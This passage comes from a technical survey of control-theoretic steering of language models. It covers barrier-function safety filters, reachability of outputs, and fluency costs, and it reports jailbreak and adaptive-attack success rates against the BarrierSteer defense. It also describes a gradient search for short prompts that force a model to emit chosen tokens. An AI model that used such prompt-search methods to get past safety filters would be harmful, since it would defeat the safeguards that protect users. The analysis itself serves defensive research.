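$$\dot V \le -\beta\,\big(V(h) - V(h_c)\big)$$

The penalty has to shrink whenever it is greater than $V(h_c)$, so it never exceeds the larger of its starting value and $V(h_c)$. Since that number is finite and $V$ is infinite at the margin, $h$ can't reach the margin. This gives an explicit floor:

$$h(t) \ge \min\big(h(0),\, h_c\big) > \varepsilon$$

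The requirement on $V$ translates into a lowest permitted rate of change for $h$. With the settings in their simulation ($\varepsilon = 0.1$, $h_c = 0.3$, $\beta = 2$), the values are:

| Distance from the limit, $h$ | Penalty $V$ | Lowest permitted $\dot h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 0.11 | 2.40 | 0.04 |

Above 0.3, $h$ may fall. Below 0.3, it has to rise.

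The controller again works through $h_1$. If $p$ is the rate at which $h_1$ would change without control, and the vector $q$ describes the effect of the input on it, the condition has the form

$$p + q \cdot u \ge b$$

where $b$ is a number computed from the current state. The permitted inputs therefore form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat surface. As in LiSeCo, the smallest change to a planned input $u_{\text{nom}}$ goes straight to that surface:

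$$u = u_{\text{nom}} + \max\left(0,\ \frac{b - p - q \cdot u_{\text{nom}}}{\|q\|^2}\right) q$$

Suppose the planned input is zero and falls short by 1. The correction then has length 2 when $q$ has length 0.5 and length 20 when $q$ has length 0.05, so a controller with a tenth of the influence needs a correction ten times as large.

An ordinary barrier function can guarantee the same floor as a Barrier Lyapunov function if it uses $h - h_c$ in place of $h$. The condition becomes $\dot h \ge -\alpha\,(h - h_c)$. If $h$ starts above $h_c$, it stays above it, and if it starts below, it rises. The floor is again $\min(h(0), h_c)$, provided the initial state also satisfies the new condition.

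### The simulation

Singh and colleagues tested their filter on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Each activation is a point on a circle, and the score measures how far the second token is from a fixed safe direction. They ran 150 trials from different starting points and compared their filter with an ordinary barrier filter whose limit is at $h = 0$.

The median closest approach to the limit was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the old one. No trial crossed the limit with either filter, but two of the new filter's 150 trials (1.3%) came closer to it than the margin of 0.1 that the theorem guarantees. These trials included no disturbances. Singh and colleagues explain that the theorem assumes a correction at every instant, while the program computes one at intervals and holds it until the next. Near the margin, the required correction changes very quickly, so a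 short delay matters. They consider this a plausible cause but haven't confirmed it by rerunning the trials with shorter intervals.

The comparison mostly shows that a filter with a target distance of 0.3 keeps a greater distance than one with a target of zero. A fairer test would give the ordinary filter the 0.3 target too. The new filter's typical input was also 56 times as large, at 24.2 compared with 0.43. On a circle of radius 1, a steady input of 24.2 would move the first token around the circle almost four times per unit of depth.

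They then added errors to the input, chosen to do as much harm as possible. With errors of up to 0.1, the ordinary filter crossed the limit in 55% of 40 trials and the new one in 18%. With errors of up to 0.2, the rates were 78% and 65%, so the extra distance lost most of its benefit.

### Which premises hold in a deployed model

The easiest premise to check is that both $h$ and $h_1$ are high enough before the first layer, because a program can compute them from the prompt. Some prompts will fail this check, and Singh and colleagues don't say what to do with them. The proofs also cover only one pass through the model. Each new token starts another pass with a longer prefix, which must meet this starting condition again.

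The proofs require a scorer with two continuous derivatives. Many classifiers don't have them, but a smooth substitute will do if the safety margin is larger than the substitute's error. But token selection isn't smooth. Under greedy selection, a tiny change in the last activation can switch the next word from a harmless one to an insult, and the true score might jump from 0.1 to 0.9. A smooth substitute has to pass through the values in between, so somewhere near the jump it is wrong by at least 0.4. With a toxicity limit of 0.5, the controller would have to keep the substitute's score below 0.1.

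If the model samples its tokens, a natural smooth score is the average toxicity of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Keeping this average below 0.1 still allows a 10% chance of a token that scores 0.9. Softmax also gives every token some probability, so no proof about the activation alone can guarantee with certainty that the sampled text will contain no toxic words.

A controller cannot correct an ordinary model continuously, because the model computes in separate layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so the controller can act about 32 times per token, and the steps between corrections cannot be made smaller without changing the model. A single layer could take $h$ from 0.05 to −0.15 before the controller could respond. *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) describes a model that replaces some of its layers with a continuous flow. A learned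 control signal steered the model's sentiment with 98% accuracy toward positive and 88% toward negative. The signal has no barrier guarantee, but a model of this kind would fit the theory better.

The assumption of unlimited input fails for a related reason. In the continuous model, the controller can move the first token at any speed and so reposition it almost instantly. In a real model, the token moves once per layer, from one point on the ellipsoid to another, and its effect on the last token is limited because attention computes a weighted average.

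Control authority is the requirement that moving the first token still affects the score. With one attention head, this effect is roughly proportional to the attention weight that links the last token to the first, so it can become very small. Singh and colleagues propose certifying control authority by checking that the determinant of the matrix behind $M$ is nonzero throughout the operating region. This check is feasible for two tokens on a circle, where the state is just two angles, but the state for a real prompt has thousands of numbers per token.

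Llama 3 8B would fail that check whatever its weights were. Its activations have 4,096 entries, but the last token's attention step depends on the first token only through 1,024 "value" numbers and one attention score for each of 32 heads. The first token can therefore influence the last one in at most 1,056 independent directions, so $M$ can't have full rank. This doesn't rule out control, because the controller only has to move the score $a$, and a nonzero $\nabla a \cdot M$ is enough for that. A program can check this weaker condition at any particular state, but not at every state the model might reach.

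### Why "almost every" model doesn't mean this one

Silvestre et al. conclude that their result holds for almost every choice of a transformer's attention weights. Their proof shows that, for a given state, the set of weights for which the result fails has zero volume. That set can differ from state to state, so the proof does not rule out that a typical model fails at some states.

Suppose a model has a single weight $p$ between 0 and 1, its state $s$ is also between 0 and 1, and control fails when $p = s$. At any given state, control fails for only one value of $p$, so almost every model works there, but every model fails at the state $s = p$. Singh and colleagues point out this gap and therefore make control authority at the actual weights a separate assumption.

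The same thing can easily happen in a transformer. For fixed weights, the determinant varies continuously with the state, so if it is positive at one state and negative at another, it is zero somewhere on any path between them. "Almost every" also refers to all full-size matrices, and the narrow matrices used in real attention heads make up a zero share of them. Training doesn't pick weights at random, so a property of nearly all weights need not hold for trained ones.

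### BarrierSteer

BarrierSteer (Tran, Verma et al., 2026) avoids the problem of control authority by overwriting the activation it measures. It also learns its safe region from data, and the region's boundary can be curved.

To collect training data, a program runs the model on prompts and responses and records the activation at layer 20 for every response token. A classifier labels each response as safe or unsafe, and every token gets the label of its response, so even polite opening words are labeled unsafe if the response is unsafe. Presenting 320 harmful requests in several ways gave about 2.75 million training examples per model.

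By default, four small neural networks $b_1, \dots, b_4$ each learn to give an activation a number. Training pushes all four numbers to zero or above for safe activations and at least one of them below zero for unsafe ones. The method then combines them into one barrier:

$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{j} e^{-\kappa\, b_j(x)}$$

For large $\kappa$, $B$ is close to the smallest of the four numbers. It never exceeds that number, so $B \ge 0$ means the activation passes all four tests.

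While the model writes, the program repeats these steps for each token:

1. It computes the new activation $x_t$ at layer 20 and evaluates the barriers.
2. If all of them are zero or above, it changes nothing.
3. Otherwise, it treats the difference from the previous token's activation, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, as a velocity and finds the closest velocity $u$ that satisfies $\nabla B(x_t) \cdot u + \alpha B(x_t) \ge 0$.
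4. It replaces $x_t$ with $x_{t-1} + u$, and the remaining layers continue from there.

Here, time advances from one token to the next at a single layer, unlike in the two theoretical papers. The third step can be solved exactly, again because the permitted velocities form a half-space.

Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies this inequality. In a simplified model where the activation moves smoothly at velocity $u$, a safe activation then stays safe, and the violation of an unsafe one shrinks by a factor of at least $e^{-\alpha}$. They note that a single correction need not reach the safe region. A one-dimensional example with $B(x) = x$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ makes the limits clearer:

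| Previous activation | New activation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.01 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.98 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, the correction restores safety because the previous token was safe. In the second, the corrected activation is only slightly better than the previous one. In the third, the activation is unsafe but already improving, so the method does not correct it. The theorem's "shrinking" therefore makes sense only relative to the previous token. Even a perfect version of the theorem would cover only the learned region at layer 20.

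### Safety and utility results for BarrierSteer

Tran and colleagues tested four models on 80 harmful requests that they had kept out of training. They presented the requests using nine known kinds of jailbreak and an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defended model. The training data came from the nine jailbreaks but not the adaptive attack. They also measured how often the models refused harmless prompts, and how well they did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each cell gives the percentage without and with BarrierSteer.

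| Model | Known attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

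The results on known attacks are excellent, but the classifier that graded the responses had also labeled the training data. The adaptive attack is a better test of whether the barrier holds, and it succeeded more than half the time on Gemma.

Qwen's math score fell by almost half, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that the method preserves utility. The steering itself may not be the cause, since the score was just as low when $\alpha$ was a tenth as large, and three other steering methods produced nearly the same drop.

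The paper's text gives $\alpha = 0.01$ for these results, but the numbers for every model except Qwen match its separate results for $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more than with no defense. At 0.1, Qwen refused 60% of harmless prompts. The right strength depends on the model, so a user has to find it by testing.

The method increased the time Qwen took to respond to one set of prompts from 35 seconds to 39, while an earlier method that searches for each correction step by step increased it to 102. The direction and size of the correction matter as well as its timing. When Tran and colleagues used the learned barriers on Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed steering vector, 18.2% of known attacks still succeeded. When the barriers instead triggered the removal of a fixed direction from the activation, 12.5% succeeded.

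To test whether safety rules can be combined, researchers trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and applied them to Qwen. On 1,120 new prompts, a single barrier reduced the share of harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. When the boundaries were flat instead of curved, the combined barriers reduced it to 2.9%.

The combined result depends heavily on $\kappa$, which was 0.01 in this experiment. When $\kappa$ is that small, $B$ is roughly the average of the barriers minus $\ln(14)/0.01$, or 264, rather than close to the smallest barrier. Unless the barriers take very large values, $B$ is far below zero even for safe activations, so any correction the method makes will be very large. At $\kappa = 1$, the subtracted number is only 2.6, and 4.3% of responses were harmful. At $\kappa = 50$, 7.6% of responses were harmful.

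Tran and colleagues say a small $\kappa$ works better because it takes more of the 14 categories into account. The size of the push is at least as likely a reason. In a separate test on Gemma with four barriers, lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 reduced the MMLU score from 71% to 44%. For the 14 combined barriers, they report only the rate of harmful responses, so it is unclear whether the remaining responses were useful.

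## Which outputs a model can be brought to produce

A controller can't guarantee a kind of text that its control inputs can't bring about, just as a thermostat can't hold a house at 20°C if the boiler can only warm it to 15°C. Amo Alonso and Pavone therefore ask which outcomes are attainable before asking how to intervene.

Which outputs a model can be brought to produce depends on what the controller is allowed to change. A controller that chooses every token could produce any text, but one that only removes tokens can reach a point where no acceptable continuation remains. A controller that changes activations can steer the output only if those changes affect it. The proofs about transformers assume that they do, a condition called control authority. The question is hardest to answer for prompts, because the user supplies only some of the words and the model chooses the ones that follow.

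### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

An output is *reachable* from a given start if some allowed sequence of control inputs leads to it. A system is *controllable* on a set of outputs if it can reach each of them from every start. It is *calibrated* if its output matches the value the user requested.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a negative, neutral or positive story, and the conversation can begin in two ways. The results are invented:

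| Opening | Asked for negative | Asked for neutral | Asked for positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | neutral | positive | negative |
| "My parcel arrived broken" | negative | neutral | neutral |

All three sentiments are reachable from "Hi", but a positive story isn't reachable from the complaint. The system is therefore controllable only on negative and neutral stories. After "Hi" it is also badly calibrated, since the story's sentiment never matches the one requested. A user who knew the pattern could get a positive story by asking for a neutral one.

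### The controllability of "AI bots"

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) asks whether a user can steer a chatbot into any state with suitable prompts. Sampling gives every text some tiny probability, so every state is reachable in a weak sense. The paper therefore calls a model controllable only if it can reach the target almost certainly. It also restricts the targets to "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that someone could piece together from text on the internet.

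In the analysis by Soatto and colleagues, the user and the bot take turns adding one token. To control the last few tokens, the user must at least be able to make the bot produce any next token by choosing the earlier text. It would be enough if, with the rest of the text fixed, each choice of one particular token led to a different next token, and these next tokens together covered the whole vocabulary. Ordinary models don't meet this condition on actual words. For example, "The capital of France is" and "The capitol of France is" probably both lead to "Paris".

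They avoid this problem by treating sentences with the same meaning as one, and they postulate that the bot's responses are effectively one-to-one between meanings. Their conclusion that AI bots are controllable depends on this postulate, which they don't prove. If the conclusion is right, a skilled adversary could steer a bot anywhere. They suggest that designers could respond with safeguards similar to obstacle avoidance in robots, the approach Miyaoka and Inoue's filter takes.

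### Prompts that force the next word

*What's the Magic Word?* rejects the restriction to meaningful sentences because it rules out strange prompts that work in practice, and instead allows any tokens in the prompt. It places a prompt of up to $k$ tokens before a fixed passage and sets a target for what comes next.

Its theorem concerns a single attention layer. Because attention averages vectors from the visible tokens, the prompt and the passage compete for influence. Let $y_\perp$ be the part of the passage's own output that is perpendicular to the target. The prompt has to cancel this part, and it can't if

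$$\|y_\perp\| > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g}\,c$$

Here $g$ is the total unnormalized attention weight of the passage, $e^{\alpha}$ is the most weight one prompt token can get, and $c$ is the greatest length of the vector it can contribute. Suppose $g = 100$, $e^\alpha = 5$ and $c = 2$. Each prompt token can then offset at most 0.1, so if $y_\perp$ has length 0.65, no prompt of six or fewer tokens reaches the target. The theorem rules out fewer targets as prompts get longer, a conclusion that *When control meets large language models* also draws.

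The theorem can only prove that a target is unreachable. It also leaves out the other layers and the nonlinear steps between them. The bound is loose if a few directions dominate the layer's weight matrices, because $\alpha$ then overestimates how much attention a prompt token can receive. If $\alpha$ is too high by 7, the threshold is about 1,100 times too high, and the theorem excludes almost no targets.

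The experiment searched for prompts that made a model produce a target token immediately after a passage, under greedy selection. The passages were 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles. For prompts of up to three tokens, the program tried every token in the vocabulary in front of the passage, kept the one that made the target most likely, and repeated. For prompts of four to ten tokens, it started with random tokens and used gradients to find candidate replacements. The table gives the share of targets it reached with at most ten prompt tokens.

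| Target | Falcon 7B | Llama 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that follows in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

Prompts of four or fewer tokens made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the random targets that the search reached, prompt length hardly depended on how unlikely the target had been. A low probability under ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model can't produce a word.

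The percentages are lower bounds, since a better search might find prompts for some of the failures. They also measure control over only one token. A prompt that makes "wonderful" follow "The film was" doesn't control the rest of the review, which could still be negative overall.

### A dialogue as a control process

*GenCtrl*, which Cheng and colleagues at Apple published in January 2026, scores whole replies. Each time step is one turn of a conversation, the start is the opening message, and the control inputs are the user's prompts. The method needs no access to the model's internals because it only samples conversations and records the scores.

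A score can take any value between 0 and 1, but a model can produce only countably many texts, so the scores it can reach are isolated points. It makes little sense to ask whether the model can reach exactly 0.3333, so Cheng and colleagues allow a tolerance $\gamma$ and divide the range into $N$ bins. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the range from 0 to 1 has ten bins.

They then calculate how many conversations are needed to find every bin that isn't too rare. Suppose a bin has a probability of at least $p$ in each conversation. The chance that $m$ independent conversations all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing at least one of $N$ such bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this to at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the second term of their bound:

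$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

The first term is there only because hitting $N$ bins takes at least $N$ samples. With $N = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.05$, the second term is $\log(0.005)/\log(0.95) = 103.3$, so 104 conversations are enough.

Cheng and colleagues tested this sample size on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They used 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution of scores, then ran the procedure 200 times. With 104 samples it met the guaranteed 95% confidence, though about 40 would have been enough in this case.

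### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate says that, with 95% confidence, the estimate includes every bin that the sampled prompts hit at least 5% of the time. A missing bin may still be reachable. For example, 104 conversations have a 35% chance of missing an output that occurs once in 100. That may not matter to someone who wants a dependable way to get positive text, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to rule out insults. Looking for outputs as rare as one in 1,000 takes 3,688 conversations, even with only two bins, "safe" and "unsafe". (An example in the paper's appendix with eight bins and the same $p$ lists 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073.)

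Like other certificates based on samples, this one covers only prompts that the sampling procedure might generate.

A model's ability to reach an output also does not guarantee that it will produce it. A model that can reach every sentiment score is flexible, but a customer service bot needs to stay positive even when users try to provoke it, so the ability to reach negative scores is a risk. Cheng and colleagues mention reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a possible use of their method.

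To test controllability, the program estimates the reachable set for many openings and keeps only the bins that appear in all of them. The aim is to find the bins that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of openings can reach. The number of openings has to be at least

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the error from bins kept wrongly and $\delta_C$ is the chance of exceeding that limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta_C = 0.025$, this gives 64 openings. All 64 estimates have to be right at once, so each now needs 198 conversations instead of 104 for an overall confidence of 95%. The total is about 12,700 conversations.

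This procedure can miss a bin that belongs in the result, although the paper says it never does, because a single failure removes a bin. If exactly 90% of openings can reach a bin, the chance that all 64 sampled openings can reach it is only about 0.1% ($0.9^{64}$). A missing bin therefore shows only that at least one sampled opening seldom leads there, which doesn't mean that more than 10% of all openings seldom do. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a version that keeps any bin reached from at least 90% of the sampled openings. It would exclude fewer bins, but the published proof doesn't cover it. If the experiments used the published procedure, their coverage figures may be too low.

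### Half the range after five turns

The experiments did not test sentiment. The closest property they tested was formality, which a trained classifier also scores from 0 to 1. In each conversation, the user asked for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality. After each miss, the model received a message built from a fixed template, which stated whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured values. This is a feedback loop, with the template as the controller. The models were SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, all with greedy selection.

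When the first prompt contained no examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned toward formal text. The controllable range grew over the turns, but Amo Alonso and Pavone report that for Gemma it still covered "barely half" of the possible scores at the end. When the first prompt included five sample stories with their formality levels, Qwen and Gemma covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 still didn't.

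Qwen and Gemma produced a wider range of outputs after one turn with examples than after five turns of feedback without them. The opposite was true of SmolLM3, so neither style of prompting is best for every model.

The feedback often made the models overshoot, even though it included the exact error. It worked well in one conversation with Qwen, where the target was 25.65% formality. Qwen's first story scored 12.27% and its second scored 25.24%. In another conversation, the target was 96.31%. Qwen's first reply scored 99.72%, and the next ones stayed between 99.62% and 99.64% as it swapped "at once" for "immediately" and "without delay". The error was within the 0.1 tolerance, so this counted as a success, but the feedback had almost no effect on it.

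### Other tasks and larger models

The results varied by task, often in ways that were hard to predict. The next table gives the share of requested outputs on which each model was controllable when the first prompt included five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | below 100% | 100% | 100% |
| An even or odd number, as requested | below 100% | 100% | below 100% |
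| A string of 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| A sentence with an average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Qwen was perfect at even and odd numbers but nearly uncontrollable on word length, where it tended to produce stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". SmolLM3 usually gave an even or odd number when asked for one, but it still didn't count as controllable. A model can be accurate on average and still fail from a few openings, and a guarantee has to cover those too.

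The reverse also happened in a test of two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL. Both could produce every level of color saturation, but the level they produced had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the level requested. They were controllable over the whole range but almost completely uncalibrated, so a user could not reliably get a particular saturation by asking for it.

Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without giving them examples, and found that larger models did better. For formality, the controllable range kept growing up to the largest model, while calibration improved mostly among the smaller models. For word length, performance rose sharply at 4 billion parameters.

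Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, which the paper compares with an error of 0.33 for random scores. The model's output did follow the request to some extent, but a model that ignored the request and always wrote text with a formality of 0.5 would have about the same average error.

Sampling tokens instead of choosing the most likely one didn't change the broad pattern, but it spread the scores out more and made the replies follow the requests less closely.

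### Would another prompt have worked?

Each of these tests used a fixed prompt template and varied mainly the requested value. The template fails to produce informal text, but other prompts might succeed. For example, a person who wanted an informal story could ask for a text message between teenagers.

The experiments support this objection. Adding five examples turned partial control of formality into full control for two models, without changing the models. The search in *What's the Magic Word?* also found prompts that nobody would think of writing, and they made very unlikely words the most likely ones.

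*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a standard transformer can almost always produce any final activations if its input vectors can be chosen freely. The main reason is that each layer adds a correction of limited size to its input. For example, suppose a layer takes a single number $x$ and returns $x + c(x)$, where $c$ is continuous and always between −1 and 1. An input of 4 gives at most 5, and an input of 6 gives at least 5, so some input from 4 to 6 gives exactly 5. The proof extends this idea to many dimensions and then to a stack of layers.

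A user's prompt can supply only the input vectors that belong to tokens in the vocabulary. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't directly cover such prompts or token-by-token generation. They also point out that an input that produces a given output can exist without anyone being able to find it in a reasonable time.

Cheng and colleagues answer the objection by limiting their claim. Their guarantees apply to one control system, which includes the scorer and the distributions of prompts and openings, and they say that the guarantees don't transfer if any of these change. They also checked by hand that the extreme formality scores were possible. This rules out a scorer that never gives those scores, but a better prompt could still exist. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that no admissible sequence of interventions can push Gemma into the missing range. This is justified only if "admissible"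 means the prompts that the template generates, and even then only for outputs that aren't too rare.

This reply is good enough for someone choosing a controller. A company that plans to control sentiment with a particular template needs to know whether that template works, not whether some undiscovered prompt would. But someone trying to rule out harmful text needs a stronger answer, because an attacker can search for that undiscovered prompt. One successful prompt proves that an output is reachable from a given starting point, but no number of failed prompts proves that it is unreachable. Proving that would take something like the attention theorem for a complete model, and *What's the Magic Word?* lists the analysis of several layers with their nonlinear steps as an open problem.

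## What control costs in fluency

A model that can produce positive text may still write badly when a controller forces it to be positive. At its strictest setting, Miyaoka and Inoue's filter turned ordinary openings into strings of cheerful hashtags, and every string passed the sentiment check. Fluency must therefore be measured separately, but several common measures don't detect the kinds of damage that controllers do.

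### How control damages text

Suppose a model has written "My flight was" and gives most of its probability to "delayed" and "cancelled". A sentiment filter blocks both, so the model chooses from the remaining words and writes "My flight was delicious". The model's activations are normal, and the loss of fluency comes entirely from blocking the words it was likely to use.

Changing a model's activations can give its later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, even though it forbids no words. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how steered activations drift away from natural ones, in length or direction, as the steering gets stronger. The text then becomes repetitive and less fluent. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used AcT to steer a small model toward the concept "carrot", and it repeatedly wrote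 "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

Early errors also lead to later ones, because the model conditions on its own output. After "My flight was delicious", a likely continuation is "with a hint of lemon". The filter does not intervene again, and each new word is probable given the words before it, but the text is no longer about a flight. Repetition continues for the same reason, since a sentence that already appears twice in the prefix is likely to appear a third time.

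An experimenter can partly separate these effects by switching the controller off after, say, 20 tokens. If the text becomes fluent again, the intervention itself caused the damage. If the text stays odd, the prefix is causing the damage to persist.

### What the measures miss

The most common measure is *perplexity*, which says how surprising a text is to a second language model. For a text of $K$ tokens,

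$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p(t_k \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

If the second model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Low values are supposed to indicate fluent text. Macocco and colleagues give examples that show how badly this can fail:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
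| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst text gets the best perplexity score because after a few repeats the next word is nearly certain. The question at the bottom is well formed but scores poorly, because it's unusual and too short to give the scoring model much context. A cheerful reply to a complaint could also score poorly if the scoring model gave an angry reply a higher probability. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with fluency ratings. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a transformer from a broad class predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence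 that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts wrongly.

The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, did better in the carrot study. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot" has three different words out of six, so its ratio is 0.5. The ratio's correlation with fluency was 0.81, mainly because the steering methods failed by repeating themselves. It ignores word order, though, so "soup the good is" gets a perfect score, and it tends to fall as texts get longer. It is also calculated for one text at a time, so it can't detect a controller that returns the same fluent sentence to every user. Comparing texts with one another would reveal this, but texts that all have to be about carrots will be similar anyway.

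A grammaticality classifier estimates whether a sentence is well formed, so it would probably accept "My flight was delicious" and might reject a natural text message. The ranking of control methods can also depend on the measure. *VISPA* (2026) compares three ways of steering a model toward particular human values. One produced the least gibberish, and another produced the least repetition.

Many recent studies ask a language model to rate fluency, often on a scale from 0 to 2. Macocco and colleagues checked their judge by rating 1,200 texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the judge and the human raters was 0.62 for fluency, 0.78 for the presence of the concept and 0.46 for following the instruction, compared with an average of 0.82 among the human raters. Under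 the judge's instructions, the fluency rating also excludes relevance and coherence with the wider context. A review that describes a flight as lemon-flavored could therefore get full marks for fluency, so relevance needs a separate rating.

Human ratings are the most direct measure of fluency, but they are expensive and raters disagree. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of judge and cites its validation on AxBench, where five people each rated 30 texts. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge therefore agreed with the raters about as well as another person would, but small differences between methods mean little at this level of agreement.

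Unrelated benchmarks, such as MMLU, test whether a model has kept its knowledge, but they are a poor measure of how well it writes. Yang and colleagues read the answers to multiple-choice questions from the probabilities of the options, so the model doesn't write any text. A model could pass this test and still start repeating itself after ten words. Weak steering improved the MMLU score for some methods. Reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the effect depended on which concept the method added.

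### Comparing methods at equal satisfaction

Nearly every method has a setting for its strength, such as $\gamma$ in the token filter or the length of a steering vector. In the earlier methods that Pynadath and Zhang set out to improve, it is the weight on the property relative to the model's own log probability. These scales have nothing in common, and comparing two methods at one setting each can reverse their ranking. The numbers in this table are invented:

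| Setting | Method A, positive texts | Method A, fluency | Method B, positive texts | Method B, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 8.5 | 60% | 9.0 |
| Medium | 95% | 7.0 | 80% | 7.5 |
| Strong | 99% | 5.0 | 95% | 5.5 |

When methods A and B both make 80% of texts positive, A scores 8.5 for fluency and B scores 7.5. When both reach 95%, A scores 7.0 and B scores 5.5. A is therefore the better method at both levels. B is more fluent at every setting only because it makes fewer texts positive than A does at the same setting, so someone who tested only the medium setting would probably recommend B.

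A fair comparison requires running each method at many strengths, plotting the property against fluency, and comparing fluency where the property is equally strong. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) plots such curves for a model that it steers toward seven types of question. For most types, the property first improves while fluency stays high, and then fluency falls. One of the paper's plots connects points only where the fluency rating is above 4.0, which makes it harder to mistake broken text for success.

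AxBench instead combines its ratings for concept, relevance and fluency into a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 in any order, so the combined score doesn't show whether the property or the fluency was rated lower. Yang and colleagues use this score to choose one strength per method for some of their tests, and they acknowledge that choosing the strength on the test prompts may make the results look slightly too good.

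Methods with a guarantee are harder to place on such a plot. If a filter rejects every text its scorer rates negative, its output always passes that scorer, and steering alone may not reach that level at any strength. One solution is to apply the same final check to every method's output, discard the texts that fail, and compare the fluency of the rest and the number of attempts needed.

### Steering compared with prompting

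Macocco and colleagues compared prompting, light fine-tuning and three steering methods on four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested a base version of each model and one trained to follow instructions. The task was to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or geography, into replies to requests like "Tell a story". Each model wrote 1,000 replies per concept and method.

In the base models, steering added the concept only by making the text much less fluent. In the instruction-tuned models, it barely worked, and the text stayed fluent because steering hardly changed it. Prompting and fine-tuning were better at both adding the concept and keeping the text fluent. However, all three steering methods beat prompting and fine-tuning when the task was to remove toxicity. This matters for sentiment because keeping a text from turning negative is more like removing a property than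 adding a topic. The toxicity result is also consistent with LiSeCo reducing negativity better than prompting did.

However, the study apparently ran each steering method at only one strength, since its 48 combinations are eight model versions times six conditions (the five methods and no control). Stronger steering might have worked on the instruction-tuned models, but how much it would have reduced fluency is unknown.

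Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with up to 500 concepts, using up to 14 strength settings per method. They measured 11 side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge and refusals. Any activation-changing method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects on average.

The next table gives some of their results for English prompts on the 9-billion-parameter model, with each method at the strength that gave it the best combined score. Each number is the change in score from the unsteered model, where scores range from 0 to 2.

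| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Fixed prompt that demands the concept | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |
| A-PSR (learned push with a gate, all layers) | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| S-PSR (the same at one layer) | 1.223 | 0.326 | 0.142 |
| HyperSteer (a network generates the vector) | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 |
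| ReFT-r1 (learned single direction) | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 |
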